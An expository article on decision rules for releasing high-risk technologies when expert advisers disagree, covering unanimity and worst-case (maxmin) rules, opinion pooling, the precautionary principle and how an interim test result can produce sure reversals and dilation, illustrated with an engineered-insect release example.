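# Decision rules for releasing high-risk technologies when experts disagree

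## Experts, release decisions and interim results

One branch of decision theory studies how decision makers should choose when the experts advising them assign different probabilities to the same danger. Regulators, companies and governments face this problem when deciding whether a new technology, such as a pesticide or an engineered organism, may leave controlled conditions. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022), in *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, have in mind climate scientists who advise the European Union on emissions and epidemiologists who advised prime ministers during the 2020 coronavirus outbreak. Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2015), in *Setting Environmental Policy When Experts Disagree*, study investment in renewable-energy research, where experts' estimates of what a policy will achieve differ.

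Under one much-studied rule, the decision maker follows the experts where they all agree and otherwise picks the option whose worst expected result across the experts is least bad. The rule works well for a one-time choice. But when a test result will arrive between the first decision and the final outcome, a regulator who follows the rule may approve a release before the test and reject it afterward, whatever the test shows. A few definitions and a small worked example will show how this can happen.

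### States, options and experts

The standard framework goes back to Leonard Savage in the 1950s and to a reformulation by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963. It starts from a set of *states of the world*, each a complete description of the facts that matter to the decision. Exactly one state is the true one, and the decision maker does not know which. An *option* (the technical literature has "act") attaches a consequence to every state. A *utility* function $u$ scores consequences on a single numerical scale. Given a probability $P(s)$ for each state $s$, the *expected utility* of an option $f$ is its average score, with the probabilities as weights:

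$$E_P[u(f)] = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

In an invented case, a company has engineered an insect to suppress a crop pest and asks a regulator for permission to release it. Release is worth +1 if the insect is harmless and −5 if it is harmful. Withholding is worth 0 either way. If $p$ is the probability of harm, release has expected utility $(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-5) = 1-6p$, which is positive exactly when $p$ is below 1 in 6, or about 17%. The decision therefore depends on $p$, which the regulator relies on her advisers to estimate.

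In this theory, an *expert* is one probability distribution over the states; Bastianello and colleagues use "expert" and "probability measure" as synonyms. A *panel* is the set $C$ of distributions that the decision maker takes into account. This drastic simplification leaves out experts' reasons and track records. It also counts every panel member equally, although Bastianello and colleagues mention that the theory can be extended to give experts different weights. The experts and the regulator share one utility scale, so experts can differ only about the odds. The theory in this form therefore can't represent an adviser who cares less than the regulator does about wild species, since that is a difference in values.

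Theorists usually add every weighted mixture of the experts' distributions to the panel because this makes the mathematics easier. The additions don't affect the two rules defined later. A mixture's expected utility for an option always lies between the lowest and highest values the experts give it, so it can't break a consensus or set a new worst case.

### Why the panel may not shrink to one probability

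A regulator could combine the experts' probability distributions into one instead of keeping the whole set, but she would have to choose how. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) found "no obvious answer" to that question once people disagree even mildly. They imagine three climate experts who put the chance of a certain rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The plain average is 0.5, but if the expert at 0.3 is the most competent, she arguably deserves more weight, which lowers the collective figure. One can also take a geometric average (multiply the probabilities, take the root, and rescale so that the total is one), or multiply and rescale without taking the root.

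With these symmetrical numbers and equal weights, all three methods give 0.5, but they give different results when the opinions are not symmetrical. Suppose one adviser puts the probability that the insect is harmful at 10% and another puts it at 50%. The plain average is 30%, the geometric average is 25%, and multiplication gives 10%. Since the threshold for release was about 17%, a regulator who uses either average will withhold the insect, while one who multiplies will release it.

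Dietrich and List think the choice among these methods should depend on the regulator's aim and on what information the experts share. They defend plain averaging as a fair procedure, though not as the best use of the evidence. To use the evidence well, they favour geometric averaging if the experts worked from shared information, and multiplication if each had private information. The regulator then has to know how far her advisers' evidence overlaps before she can work out their combined opinion, and she may well not know that.

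There are also formal obstacles to using a single weighted average of the experts' probabilities. A regulator could treat the experts' stated opinions as evidence and revise her own probabilities accordingly. *Support for geometric pooling* reports that, when everyone starts from a common distribution, a plain weighted average that gives every expert positive weight cannot reproduce her conclusions except in trivial cases. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2011), in *Aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, consider a decision maker who shares the experts' utilities and respects their agreements in a precise sense. They show that respecting agreements in this sense is equivalent to her having a set of possible weightings of the experts, which may contain more than one.

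A regulator can still average the experts' distributions, but doing so adds her own judgement to theirs. The alternative is to keep all the distributions and look for a decision rule that works on the set. In *Multiple Beliefs, Dominance and Dynamic Consistency*, Ekholm and Baker (2021) use "ambiguity" for situations in which nobody can assign definite probabilities to important uncertainties, and they include the case of a decision maker who cannot combine her sources.

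### Unanimity and the worst case

The *unanimity rule* is the cautious way to compare options with a set of distributions. The decision maker prefers one option to another only if every expert gives it the higher expected utility. In symbols, with $\succsim^*$ for "at least as good by unanimity",

$$f \succsim^* g \quad\text{if and only if}\quad E_P[u(f)] \ge E_P[u(g)] \ \text{ for every } P \text{ in } C.$$

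The rule, under which one dissenting expert is enough to block a ranking, is usually named after Truman Bewley. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), first circulated in 1986, stated it with strict inequality and traced its motive to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not.

That is also why the unanimity rule cannot rank some options. If one adviser puts harm at 10% and another at 20%, release has an expected utility of 0.4 for one and −0.2 for the other, so unanimity ranks neither release nor withholding above the other. Bastianello and colleagues give a more structured example, in which the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide may be low, medium or high. All the experts put "low" at one third, but their figures for "medium" range from one sixth to one half, and "high" takes up the remainder.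 Policy $f$ yields 10 if sensitivity is low or high, and policy $g$ yields 10 if it is medium or high; otherwise each yields nothing. All the experts agree that $g$ has a 2/3 probability of yielding 10. The expert with the lowest figure for "medium" gives $f$ a probability of 5/6 and so prefers it to $g$, but the expert with the highest figure gives $f$ a probability of 1/2 and prefers $g$, so unanimity cannot rank the two policies.

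A gap of this kind differs from indifference. For Bewley, a decision-maker is indifferent between two options only when every distribution gives them equal expected value. If the regulator were indifferent between releasing and withholding, any small bonus for release would make it the better choice. With advisers at 10% and 20%, a bonus of 0.1 raises their valuations of release to 0.5 and −0.1, but they still disagree about whether to release.

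Regulators still have to decide. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, observe that the preferences one can solidly justify are often incomplete in just this way, "yet decisions eventually have to be made". Something has to fill the gaps, and a leading candidate is the *worst-case rule*: choose the option whose lowest expected utility across the experts is highest. With $\succsim^\#$ for "at least as good by the worst case",

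$$f \succsim^\# g \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)] \ \ge\ \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(g)].$$

Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave it its modern foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. In the climate example, the lowest expected payoff is 5 for $f$ and about 6.7 for $g$, so the decision maker chooses $g$. Bastianello and colleagues identify the rule with the precautionary principle, though they acknowledge that the principle has no single accepted definition.

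The worst-case rule judges a release by the lowest expected utility that any expert's estimate implies. When both advisers put the probability of harm at 10%, releasing the insect has an expected utility of 0.4, well above zero. The rule is therefore much less strict than one that considers only the worst possible outcome, which here is −5. A regulator following that stricter rule would never release anything that might do harm.

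The worst-case rule gives each option a single number, so it ranks every pair. It also never contradicts a consensus: if every expert values $f$ above $g$, then the expert most pessimistic about $f$ still values it above $g$, and that expert's value for $g$ is at least $g$'s lowest value. A decision maker can therefore combine it with the unanimity rule to form the *consensus-or-worst-case rule*, applying unanimity where it gives an answer and the worst case where it does not. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues found axioms under which both rules use the same set $C$ and the same utilities. The combined rule leads to the same final choice as the worst-case rule alone, but its unanimity part identifies the choices that the regulator could defend to any member of the panel.

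### The trap count

Suppose the regulator now has two advisers, A and B, and a field trial. Both advisers put the probability of harm at 10%, so both value release at 0.4. The regulator should therefore release the technology under both the unanimity rule and the worst-case rule.

During the trial, staff will set traps around the plot, count the insects caught, and record the result as "few" or "many". Both experts give each result a probability of one half, but they disagree about what it would mean. A thinks a large catch would be a sign that the insect persists in the environment, so she puts the probability of harm at 20% after "many" and 0% after "few". B thinks a small catch would be a sign that insects have escaped from the plot, so he puts the probability of harm at 20% after "few" and 0% after "many".

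Since the count matters as well as the harm, there are four states, and the experts' distributions over them are quite different.

| State | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, few caught | 50% | 40% |
| Harmful, few caught | 0% | 10% |
| Harmless, many caught | 40% | 50% |
| Harmful, many caught | 10% | 0% |

Bayes' rule gives each expert's opinion once the count is in: discard the states that the result has excluded, and rescale the rest so that they add up to one. Suppose the traps are full. A gave "harmful, many caught" 10% and "harmless, many caught" 40%, which makes 50% for a large catch overall. Her revised probability of harm is

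$$P_A(\text{harm} \mid \text{many}) = \frac{P_A(\text{harm and many})}{P_A(\text{many})} = \frac{0.10}{0.10+0.40} = 0.20.$$

The same sum for B is 0 divided by 0.50, which is zero. After a small catch the two change places.

Theorists most often update a panel by *expert-by-expert updating*, usually called full Bayesian updating. Each member revises by Bayes' rule, and the panel keeps all the revised opinions. If every member gives an event $E$ positive probability, the new panel is $C_E = \{P(\cdot \mid E) : P \in C\}$. In Bewley's version of unanimity, the decision maker likewise conditions each distribution separately after learning $E$, then checks whether they all still favour the same option.

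The insect panel's disagreement is unusual because A and B both start at 10% but differ over what the evidence means, so their estimates diverge after the count. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) has a more ordinary case, with a range of probabilities for some state, from 0.3 to 0.7, that can be read as a panel. All its members accept that a certain signal appears 80% of the time if the state holds and 20% of the time if it does not. When the signal arrives, the most sceptical member moves from 0.3 to $0.24/(0.24+0.14)$, about 0.63, and the least sceptical from 0.7 to about 0.90. Their estimates move in the same direction and end up somewhat closer together because the members differ only in where they start.

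Their initial agreement thus hides a disagreement. A assigns the whole 10% to states with a large catch, while B assigns it all to states with a small one. Theorists of collective choice call agreement based on different probabilities spurious unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) also covers cases where the parties' tastes conflict as well as their probabilities. A and B have no conflict of tastes, but their shared verdict on release still rests on incompatible accounts of the trial.

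### Planning around an interim result

The trap count is an *interim result*, meaning partial information that the regulator knows in advance will arrive before all the uncertainty is gone. After a small catch, B still sees a 20% chance of harm, and after a large one, A does. Ekholm and Baker have a similar example in which a laboratory has two months to develop a vaccine against one of two virus strains. One virologist gives strain A a 90% probability and a colleague gives it 10%. After a month the laboratory will learn which strain it is, but not which vaccine will work.

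Anyone who expects an interim result can make a *contingent plan*, which sets out in advance what to do after each possible result. Ekholm and Baker's laboratory must choose which of three vaccines to work on in the first month and what to do in the second month for each strain, so it has 27 possible plans. If the insect regulator decides only after the count, she has four: release whatever the count, withhold whatever the count, release only after "few", or release only after "many".

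A decision maker is *dynamically consistent* if the plan she judges best beforehand is still the one she judges best after each interim result. Ekholm and Baker point out that a planner who fails this test cannot attribute her change of mind to surprise, since she foresaw every result and planned a response to it. Bastianello and colleagues use a more precise version. Let $fEg$ be the plan that follows $f$ if $E$ occurs and $g$ if it does not. The decision maker should prefer $f$ to $g$ after learning $E$ exactly when she prefers $fEg$ to $g$ beforehand. In the insect case, she should want to release after a small catch exactly when, before the count, she would have preferred "release only after few" to withholding throughout.

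*Consequentialism* is the condition that, after an interim result, only outcomes that are still possible count. (Moral philosophers use the word for something else.) Once the traps have come up nearly empty, "release whatever the count" and "release only after few" lead to the same release, so the regulator should be indifferent between them, even though they differ on what to do after a large catch. The sharper version of dynamic consistency already implies this condition. If $f$ and $g$ agree everywhere on $E$, then $fEg$ is identical to $g$, and the decision maker must rank $f$ and $g$ equally after $E$. The looser version, about best plans, does not imply it, because someone could keep to her plan by giving weight to outcomes that can no longer happen.

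A single expert who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule meets both conditions. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) notes that, with one probability distribution, dynamic consistency holds in any decision problem. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) restates the standard theorem, which includes the converse that an expected-utility maximiser is dynamically consistent only if she updates by Bayes' rule on *some* view of how the evidence comes about. That view need not be correct or shared by others, so A and B can draw opposite conclusions from the same traps without either of them making a mistake in reasoning.

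A's figures illustrate this. She values release at 1 after a small catch and at $1 - 6 \times 0.2 = -0.2$ after a large one. Before the count, the plan "release only after few" is worth half of 1 to her, or 0.5, compared with 0.4 for releasing whatever the count. Whichever count comes in, she has no reason to depart from the plan. B would likewise have no reason to depart from the opposite plan, "release only after many", which he also values at 0.5.

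## The case for releasing on consensus and otherwise choosing the best worst case

Without the trap count, the regulator decides once and has no later result to plan for. The consensus-or-worst-case rule then has a strong defence, based on what she could say to a critic afterwards. Gilboa and colleagues call a choice *objectively rational* if the decision maker can convince others that she is right to make it, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince her that she is wrong.

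"Convince" here means something close to "prove". To defend release as objectively rational, the regulator would start from accepted facts and her own values and show, by logic and statistics, that release is at least as good as withholding. For her choices to be subjectively rational, they must not contradict the evidence or one another, but she need not be able to derive each of them. With advisers at 10% and 20%, neither she nor her critics can prove their case about release.

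In a longer working-paper version, Gilboa and colleagues compare the two notions with criminal and civil law. A criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt and otherwise acquits. A civil court has no such obvious default and must find for one party, sometimes on grounds that would not persuade everybody. A regulator who must answer every application is in a similar position. She can prove her case for some decisions, and for the rest she needs a rule she can apply without embarrassment.

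In the same working paper, Gilboa and colleagues set a higher standard for objectivity than the unanimity formula does. They call a view objective when people share it for more than coincidental reasons and expect other reasonable people to accept it. The formula gives full weight even to a spurious agreement, like the one between A and B.

### From two conditions to the worst case

Gilboa and colleagues connect the unanimity ranking $\succsim^*$ to the regulator's final ranking $\succsim^\#$ through two conditions. Both are easiest to state using a *sure option*, which has the same utility in every state.

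- *Consistency*: if $f \succsim^* g$, then $f \succsim^\# g$.
- *Default to Certainty*: if $x$ is a sure option and $f \succsim^* x$ does not hold, then $x \succ^\# f$.

Consistency is hard to reject. If every expert values $f$ at least as highly as $g$, a regulator who ranks $g$ strictly higher can be proved wrong. Gilboa and colleagues treat Consistency as almost part of the definition of subjective rationality. Default to Certainty is much more demanding, because it requires the regulator to choose a sure option over an uncertain one if even a single expert objects to the uncertain one.

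A third adviser, C, who puts the probability of harm at 20%, illustrates the condition. Release has an expected value of 0.4 by A's and B's estimates and −0.2 by C's, while withholding is worth 0 in every state. Because C objects, the advisers do not unanimously prefer release, so Default to Certainty directly favors withholding.

The condition does not directly cover a choice between two uncertain options, but the 2010 theorem does. If the regulator's final ranking is complete, transitive and continuous (it has no sudden jumps when the odds inside an option change slightly), then it satisfies Consistency and Default to Certainty exactly when it is the worst-case ranking with the same panel and utilities as the unanimity ranking. The proof measures an option $f$ by comparing it with a sure option $x$ of utility $v$. Let $m(f)$ be the lowest expected utility that any expert gives to $f$.

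1. If $v \le m(f)$, every expert values $f$ at least as highly as $x$. So $f \succsim^* x$, and by Consistency $f \succsim^\# x$.
2. If $v > m(f)$, at least one expert values $f$ below $x$. So $f \succsim^* x$ fails, and by Default to Certainty $x \succ^\# f$.
3. The regulator therefore switches from $f$ to the sure option exactly when its utility rises above $m(f)$.
4. Now take two uncertain options with $m(f) > m(g)$, and pick a sure option $x$ whose utility lies between the two figures. By step 1, $f \succsim^\# x$. By step 2, $x \succ^\# g$. Transitivity gives $f \succ^\# g$.
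5. If $m(f) = m(g)$, continuity makes both options exactly as good as the same sure option, so the regulator is indifferent between them.

This is the worst-case rule. It involves a minimum, although neither of the two conditions does, only because one objector is enough to reject an uncertain option in favor of a sure one.

In practice, the outcome of withholding is rarely certain, and when it isn't, the rule can favour release even if an expert objects. Suppose the crop pest may spread without the insect, causing a loss of 1, and that release would prevent this. A puts the chance of a spread at 30%, and so now values withholding at −0.3. B and C think the pest will not spread.

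| Option | A | B | C | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Withhold, if the pest cannot spread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold, if the pest may spread | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

C still values withholding (0) above release (−0.2), so the panel remains divided. But the lowest value for release is now higher than the lowest value for withholding, so the regulator releases the insect. Comparing each option with a sure loss of 0.25 shows why. All three advisers would rather release than accept that loss, and A would rather accept it than withhold. Under the two conditions, release therefore ranks above the sure loss, which ranks above withholding.

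The theorem also implies that anyone who rejects the worst-case rule but wants a complete, transitive and continuous ranking that respects every consensus must sometimes rank an uncertain option at least as high as a sure one over an expert's objection. A regulator who averages her advisers' probabilities does this routinely. To argue that she is wrong, a defender of the worst-case rule has to justify Default to Certainty itself.

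Gilboa and colleagues also have a weaker condition, Caution, under which the regulator may be indifferent between the sure option and the contested one. Caution gives the same result only with further assumptions about the final ranking. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) applies it to a different incomplete ranking, in which a decision maker can establish only simple lower bounds on an option's value. Caution leads her to judge each option by its lower bound. In both theories, the decision maker credits an uncertain option only with the value she can establish beyond objection.

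### Wald, hedging and the precautionary principle

Bastianello and colleagues trace the worst-case rule to Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory of 1950. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for it, including *uncertainty aversion*, meaning that if two options are equally good, a fifty-fifty mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Suppose one option yields 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, and another option does the reverse. A decision maker with no information about the odds may be indifferent between them. An equal mixture of the two has an expected payoff of 0.5 in either state, so the unknown odds no longer matter. Under the worst-case rule, each option alone is worth 0 and the mixture is worth 0.5. Someone who maximised expected utility with a single probability could not be indifferent between the two options and still strictly prefer the mixture.

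Gilboa and Schmeidler had to assume that such hedging is attractive, but in the 2010 theorem this follows from Default to Certainty. The working paper describes an imaginary adviser who warns an official against turning down a hedge of this kind, because a taste for unknown odds may suit a gambler but "doesn't look very good for a public figure". The argument is partly about reputation, so an official who cares little for reputation could dismiss it. Gilboa and colleagues accept this, and regard which axioms people will find convincing as an empirical question.

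If the panel contains every conceivable probability distribution, the worst-case rule reduces to maximin, a stricter rule that compares options only by their worst outcomes. Philosophers have used maximin to make sense of the precautionary principle, which in its stronger forms requires protective measures against serious harm even while the science is unsettled. Bastianello and colleagues cite Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) for the philosophical case for this reading. Gardiner would apply the principle only to realistic outcomes, so a far-fetched catastrophe would not justify precautions. With that restriction, the principle covers far fewer cases than campaigners for strong precaution usually have in mind.

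For a regulator with a panel, Gardiner's restriction becomes a test of which opinions to admit, because the rule is only as reasonable as the opinions it uses. If an adviser declared without evidence that the insect was certain to be harmful, admitting that opinion would reduce the lowest value of release to −5, and no plausible benefit could make up for that.

### How people choose when the odds are unclear

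The best-known evidence that people avoid unknown odds is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example, and the climate example of Bastianello and colleagues is a version of it. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are blue or green, and an unknown number between 15 and 45 are blue. People commonly prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also prefer betting on "blue or green" to betting on "red or green".

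No single probability can justify both choices. Anyone who prefers red to blue must think that fewer than 30 balls are blue, and therefore that more than 60 are red or green, which makes "red or green" the better bet. The worst-case rule, however, yields both choices. It favors red over blue because red wins with probability 1/3, while blue may win with a probability as low as 1/6. The bets on "blue or green" and "red or green" match the climate policies $g$ and $f$, and the rule chose $g$.

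The pattern supports the rule less than it seems to. Someone who worried only that there might be 29 or 31 blue balls would make the same two choices, because 30 red balls are better than 29 blue ones and 60 winning balls are better than 59. The choices therefore show some aversion to unknown odds, but they don't show that people judge each bet by its worst case across the whole range. Also, people betting on the urn lack information, whereas the regulator has precise figures that conflict.

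Conflict among sources can also create ambiguity. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, cites work by Einhorn and Hogarth, by Viscusi and Magat, and by Cabantous on this point. It is therefore reasonable to model a divided panel with the tools built for Ellsberg's urn. But this doesn't settle whether a regulator *ought* to act on the most pessimistic figure, since people might dislike conflict among advisers for reasons they would reject on reflection.

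### One pessimist on a large panel

Suppose that 99 advisers put harm at 10% and one puts it at 20%. As long as withholding is a sure option worth 0, the regulator who follows the rule withholds the insect, just as she did with a panel of three, however many advisers put harm at 10%. Gilboa and colleagues' working paper gives a starker case, in which an option yields 1 in every state but one, where it yields a tiny loss, and the alternative is a sure 0. If the panel contains every possible distribution, almost all of its members favour the first option. The regulator must still refuse it because a few members put nearly all their probability on the bad state. Gilboa and colleagues call Caution "rather extreme".

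A pessimist has less power than this suggests when both options are uncertain. The regulator takes the lowest value given to each option, and the two values may come from different advisers. In the example with the spreading pest, C was the pessimist about release and A the pessimist about withholding, and C was overruled. But when a sure option is available, an adviser who objects to the uncertain one can veto it, and nothing in the formula prevents this.

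Gilboa and colleagues' main answer concerns who belongs on the panel. They write that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, much like the choice of a significance level in statistics. Gajdos and colleagues developed a version of the worst-case rule in which the decision maker uses only some of the probability distributions the evidence allows. If the regulator in the example has good reason to leave out the adviser at 20%, she can release. Under Yang's less drastic remedy, the regulator keeps every adviser but considers a limited set of weightings and takes the worst result among those. Either way, she has to decide how far to trust the outlier without guidance from the rule.

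The theory also assumes that advisers report honestly. An adviser whose estimate was 10% could stop the release by claiming 20%, even if all her colleagues were honest. If the regulator instead averaged a hundred opinions, the same exaggeration would move the average by only a tenth of a percentage point. Gilboa and colleagues deliberately set strategic advice aside, but regulators often hear from people with a stake in the outcome.

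Lara Buchak has an ethical argument for heavy caution that doesn't depend on expert disagreement. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019), she holds that reasonable people differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes, even when they agree on the probabilities. She concludes that someone who chooses for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should take only risks that every reasonable person would take. This would explain why a regulator may be more cautious for the public than for herself.

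Buchak measures caution by giving worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. In one of her illustrations, a cautious person replaces the probability of doing at least so well by its square. Apply that to the insect when all advisers agree on 10%. The regulator starts from the bad outcome, −5, and adds the possible improvement of 6, weighted by 0.9 squared:

$$-5 + 0.81 \times 6 = -0.14.$$

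She would withhold the insect, although every adviser values release at 0.4 and the consensus-or-worst-case rule approves it. So Buchak's argument does not really defend the rule. It can forbid a release that the rule allows, and the worst case never decides alone, because better outcomes always keep some weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) goes further and argues that caution about risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than dislike of unknown probabilities. If that is right, precaution should depend on how bad the harm would be and who would suffer it, not on whether the panel is divided.

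### Risks on both sides

Cass Sunstein and other critics object that banning a technology can itself do harm, so precaution against every serious uncertain harm may require both banning the technology and not banning it. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) surveys this criticism and gives examples. Limits on genetically modified crops could leave future generations short of food, and a ban on pesticides in a poor country may help malaria spread.

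This objection seems decisive against the rule "avoid any option that might be harmful". The worst-case rule avoids the problem because the regulator assesses withholding in the same way as release and then compares two numbers. In the pest example, either option could cause harm, and the rule still gives an answer. Default to Certainty favours options with a known value, whether or not they preserve the status quo. If the regulator knew exactly what would happen after a release and had no idea what would happen without it, the condition would favour release.

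The result then depends heavily on the values she assigns to withholding. The first version of the example stipulated a value of 0 for everybody. If an agency studies the dangers of a new product at length but simply enters 0 for withholding it, the rule will favour withholding, and critics would be right to complain. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar point out that people find it hard to miss what they never had, so this mistake is easy to make. They also mention versions of the precautionary principle by Gardiner and by Jonathan Aldred that count the losses from not taking a risk. In 2005 Sunstein wanted to replace the principle with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but by 2021 he had accepted that it has a role.

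Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar argue that possible harms from a release can count for more than missed benefits of the same size because the people at risk may not have consented. A person may choose to play Russian roulette with their own life but not with someone else's, however small the chance of death. Farmers and neighbours near the trial plot have not agreed to bear the risk of an escaped insect. The argument fits releases into a shared environment well, but it is less helpful when withholding also endangers people, since the farmers who would lose their crops to the pest have not consented to that either.

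### Whether precaution is a decision rule

In *Environmental Risk Analysis* (2012), Jan Sprenger rejects attempts to turn precaution into a formula, partly on the basis of a 2006 result by Martin Peterson. Peterson examined rules that require choosing the act less likely to lead to a fatal outcome when the fatal outcomes are equally bad. He showed that such rules conflict with three modest demands on rational choice: preferences should form a complete and transitive order, they should respect dominance, and moving probability from bad outcomes to good ones should only make an act more desirable. The conflict arises because under these rules no benefit can compensate for even a slight increase in the chance of a fatal outcome.

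The worst-case rule lets a larger benefit make up for a higher probability of harm. Suppose either of two insects would cause a loss of 5 if harmful, and the first would bring a benefit of 1 if harmless and the second a benefit of 2. All the advisers put the probability of harm at 10% for the first and 11% for the second. The first is then worth $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$ and the second $0.89 \times 2 - 0.11 \times 5 = 1.23$. Peterson's rule selects the first insect, while the regulator who follows the worst-case rule chooses the second. Her ranking is complete and transitive, and moving probability from harm to benefit raises every adviser's valuation of an option, including the lowest, so Peterson's proof refutes a cruder principle than the one she follows.

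Sprenger's other reasons apply more directly. Scientists often cannot give meaningful probabilities for extreme events such as runaway climate change, and in those cases the expert distributions that the rule depends on are doubtful. He would apply precaution earlier, when scientists build and use their models. He considers a policy that permits some hazard precautionary enough if diverse and structurally different models indicate that the hazard may be negligible. William Nordhaus's 1991 economic model implied that it was best to cut greenhouse gases very little unless climate damage turned out to be high. Nicholas Stern's 2007 study reached the opposite conclusion. Sprenger argues that basing policy on Nordhaus's model alone would have been incautious, even if it had been the best available.

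Others share the doubt about formulas. *The precautionary principle* presents the principle as guidance for framing a decision, for example by listing all feasible alternatives and including outcomes science has not yet confirmed. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single rule captures precaution and looks instead to the varied practices of navigators. A defender of the consensus-or-worst-case rule can accept all this, because the theorem rests on Consistency and Default to Certainty, and neither condition depends on what treaties or ordinary speakers mean by precaution.

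Sprenger's standard is close to the unanimity half of the rule. A regulator who releases a technology only when very different models agree that the danger is small is looking for consensus among models instead of experts. But Sprenger also cares how independent the models are. The panel doesn't reflect independence, because an adviser whose distribution matches a colleague's adds nothing to the panel, whether the adviser copied it or reached it separately.

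His second case, the conservation of the Sumatran rhino, shows why independence matters. In a 1987 analysis based on experts' probability estimates, captive breeding had the highest expected utility of several measures. Policy makers adopted it, with disastrous results. Sprenger notes that captive breeding is especially vulnerable to accidents in the captive population, so underestimating that hazard can badly distort the comparison. In 2005 Helen Regan and colleagues reanalysed the problem by asking how far the estimates could be wrong before each measure fell below an acceptable standard. The worst-case rule would protect a regulator from such an underestimate only if at least one of her advisers had rated the hazard high enough. If all of them had underestimated it, she would have had a consensus for captive breeding.

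## How an interim result can reverse the verdict

The theorem behind the consensus-or-worst-case rule covers a single decision by the regulator. In the insect example, she can decide twice, today and again after staff count the traps. Suppose the full release would start only after the count, so her second ruling replaces the first. She applies the same rule both times, and advisers A and B revise their opinions by Bayes' rule in between.

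| | Before the count | After a small catch | After a large catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability of harm | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| B's probability of harm | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| A's value for release | 0.4 | 1 | −0.2 |
| B's value for release | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Lowest value for release | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Verdict (withholding is worth 0) | Release | Withhold | Withhold |

Before the count, both advisers value release at 0.4, so the regulator approves it by consensus. If the catch is small, A becomes certain that the insect is harmless, but B now values release at −0.2. The unanimity rule no longer ranks the two options, so the regulator turns to the worst-case rule, compares −0.2 with 0, and withholds. If the catch is large, the advisers' valuations are swapped and she withholds again. This is a *sure reversal* because, on the day she approved the release, she could have announced that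 she would withdraw her approval after the count.

Neither adviser would act like this alone, because a single expert who updates by Bayes' rule keeps to her plan. But the regulator uses B's figure of −0.2 after a small catch and A's figure of −0.2 after a large one, even though neither adviser expects release to look bad after both results.

By both advisers' estimates, the reversal leaves the regulator worse off. Releasing regardless of the count is worth 0.4 to both advisers, while releasing after only one of the two counts is worth 0.5 to one and −0.1 to the other. Releasing regardless is therefore the best plan when judged by its worst case before the count is known. But the regulator's two later rulings amount to withholding regardless of the count, which is worth 0 to both.

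The reversal comes from the worst-case rule, which the regulator now needs because the count has made her advisers disagree. The unanimity rule alone gives no ranking after the count and would never have led her to withhold. Bastianello and colleagues cite a proof by Ghirardato and co-authors that the unanimity ranking stays dynamically consistent when each expert updates separately.

### Dilation

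Before the count, the advisers' probabilities of harm all sat at 10%. Afterwards they run from 0% to 20%, whichever count comes in. Statisticians call this *dilation*. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, give a formal definition. Write $\underline{P}(H)$ and $\overline{P}(H)$ for the lowest and highest probabilities that members of the panel give to an event $H$. With finitely many possible results $E_1, \dots, E_n$, the results strictly dilate $H$ if

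$$\underline{P}(H \mid E_i) \;<\; \underline{P}(H) \;\le\; \overline{P}(H) \;<\; \overline{P}(H \mid E_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The effect can be much larger than in the insect case. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for sets of probabilities*, repeat a standard example with two tosses of a fair coin. Everyone agrees that each toss has a 1/2 chance of heads, but nobody knows whether the second toss depends on the first. If $p$ is the probability of two heads, the chance of heads on the second toss is $2p$ after heads on the first and $1-2p$ after tails. Since $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1/2, seeing the first toss land either way changes the chance of heads on the second from exactly 1/2 to anything from 0 to 1.

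Gong and Meng give a medical example. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, join a trial that randomly assigns one of them to treatment I and the other to treatment II. At first, the chance that Oreta improves more than Tang is 1/2, because whichever treatment is better, each patient is equally likely to get it. Once the doctors reveal who got which treatment, that reasoning no longer applies. The chance now depends on which treatment is better, and nobody has any evidence about that.

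In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) describe dilation as a uniform loss of precision. They note that it conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

The three prisoners puzzle shows how the extreme figures arise. The authorities have picked one of three prisoners at random for parole and will execute the other two. The first prisoner asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. If the first prisoner is the one paroled, the guard can name either, and he names the second with an unknown probability $\delta$. If the guard names the second, the first prisoner's chance of parole is $\delta/(1+\delta)$. If he names the third, it is $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. The chance was exactly 1/3 before the question, but after either answer it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1/2.

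A prisoner who fears the worst after either answer puts his chances at zero both times. But the first zero requires $\delta = 0$ and the second requires $\delta = 1$, so no single assumption about the guard gives both. Gong and Meng liken this to overfitting, which is fitting a model too closely to its data. The regulator does something similar when she uses B's reading of a small catch and A's reading of a large one.

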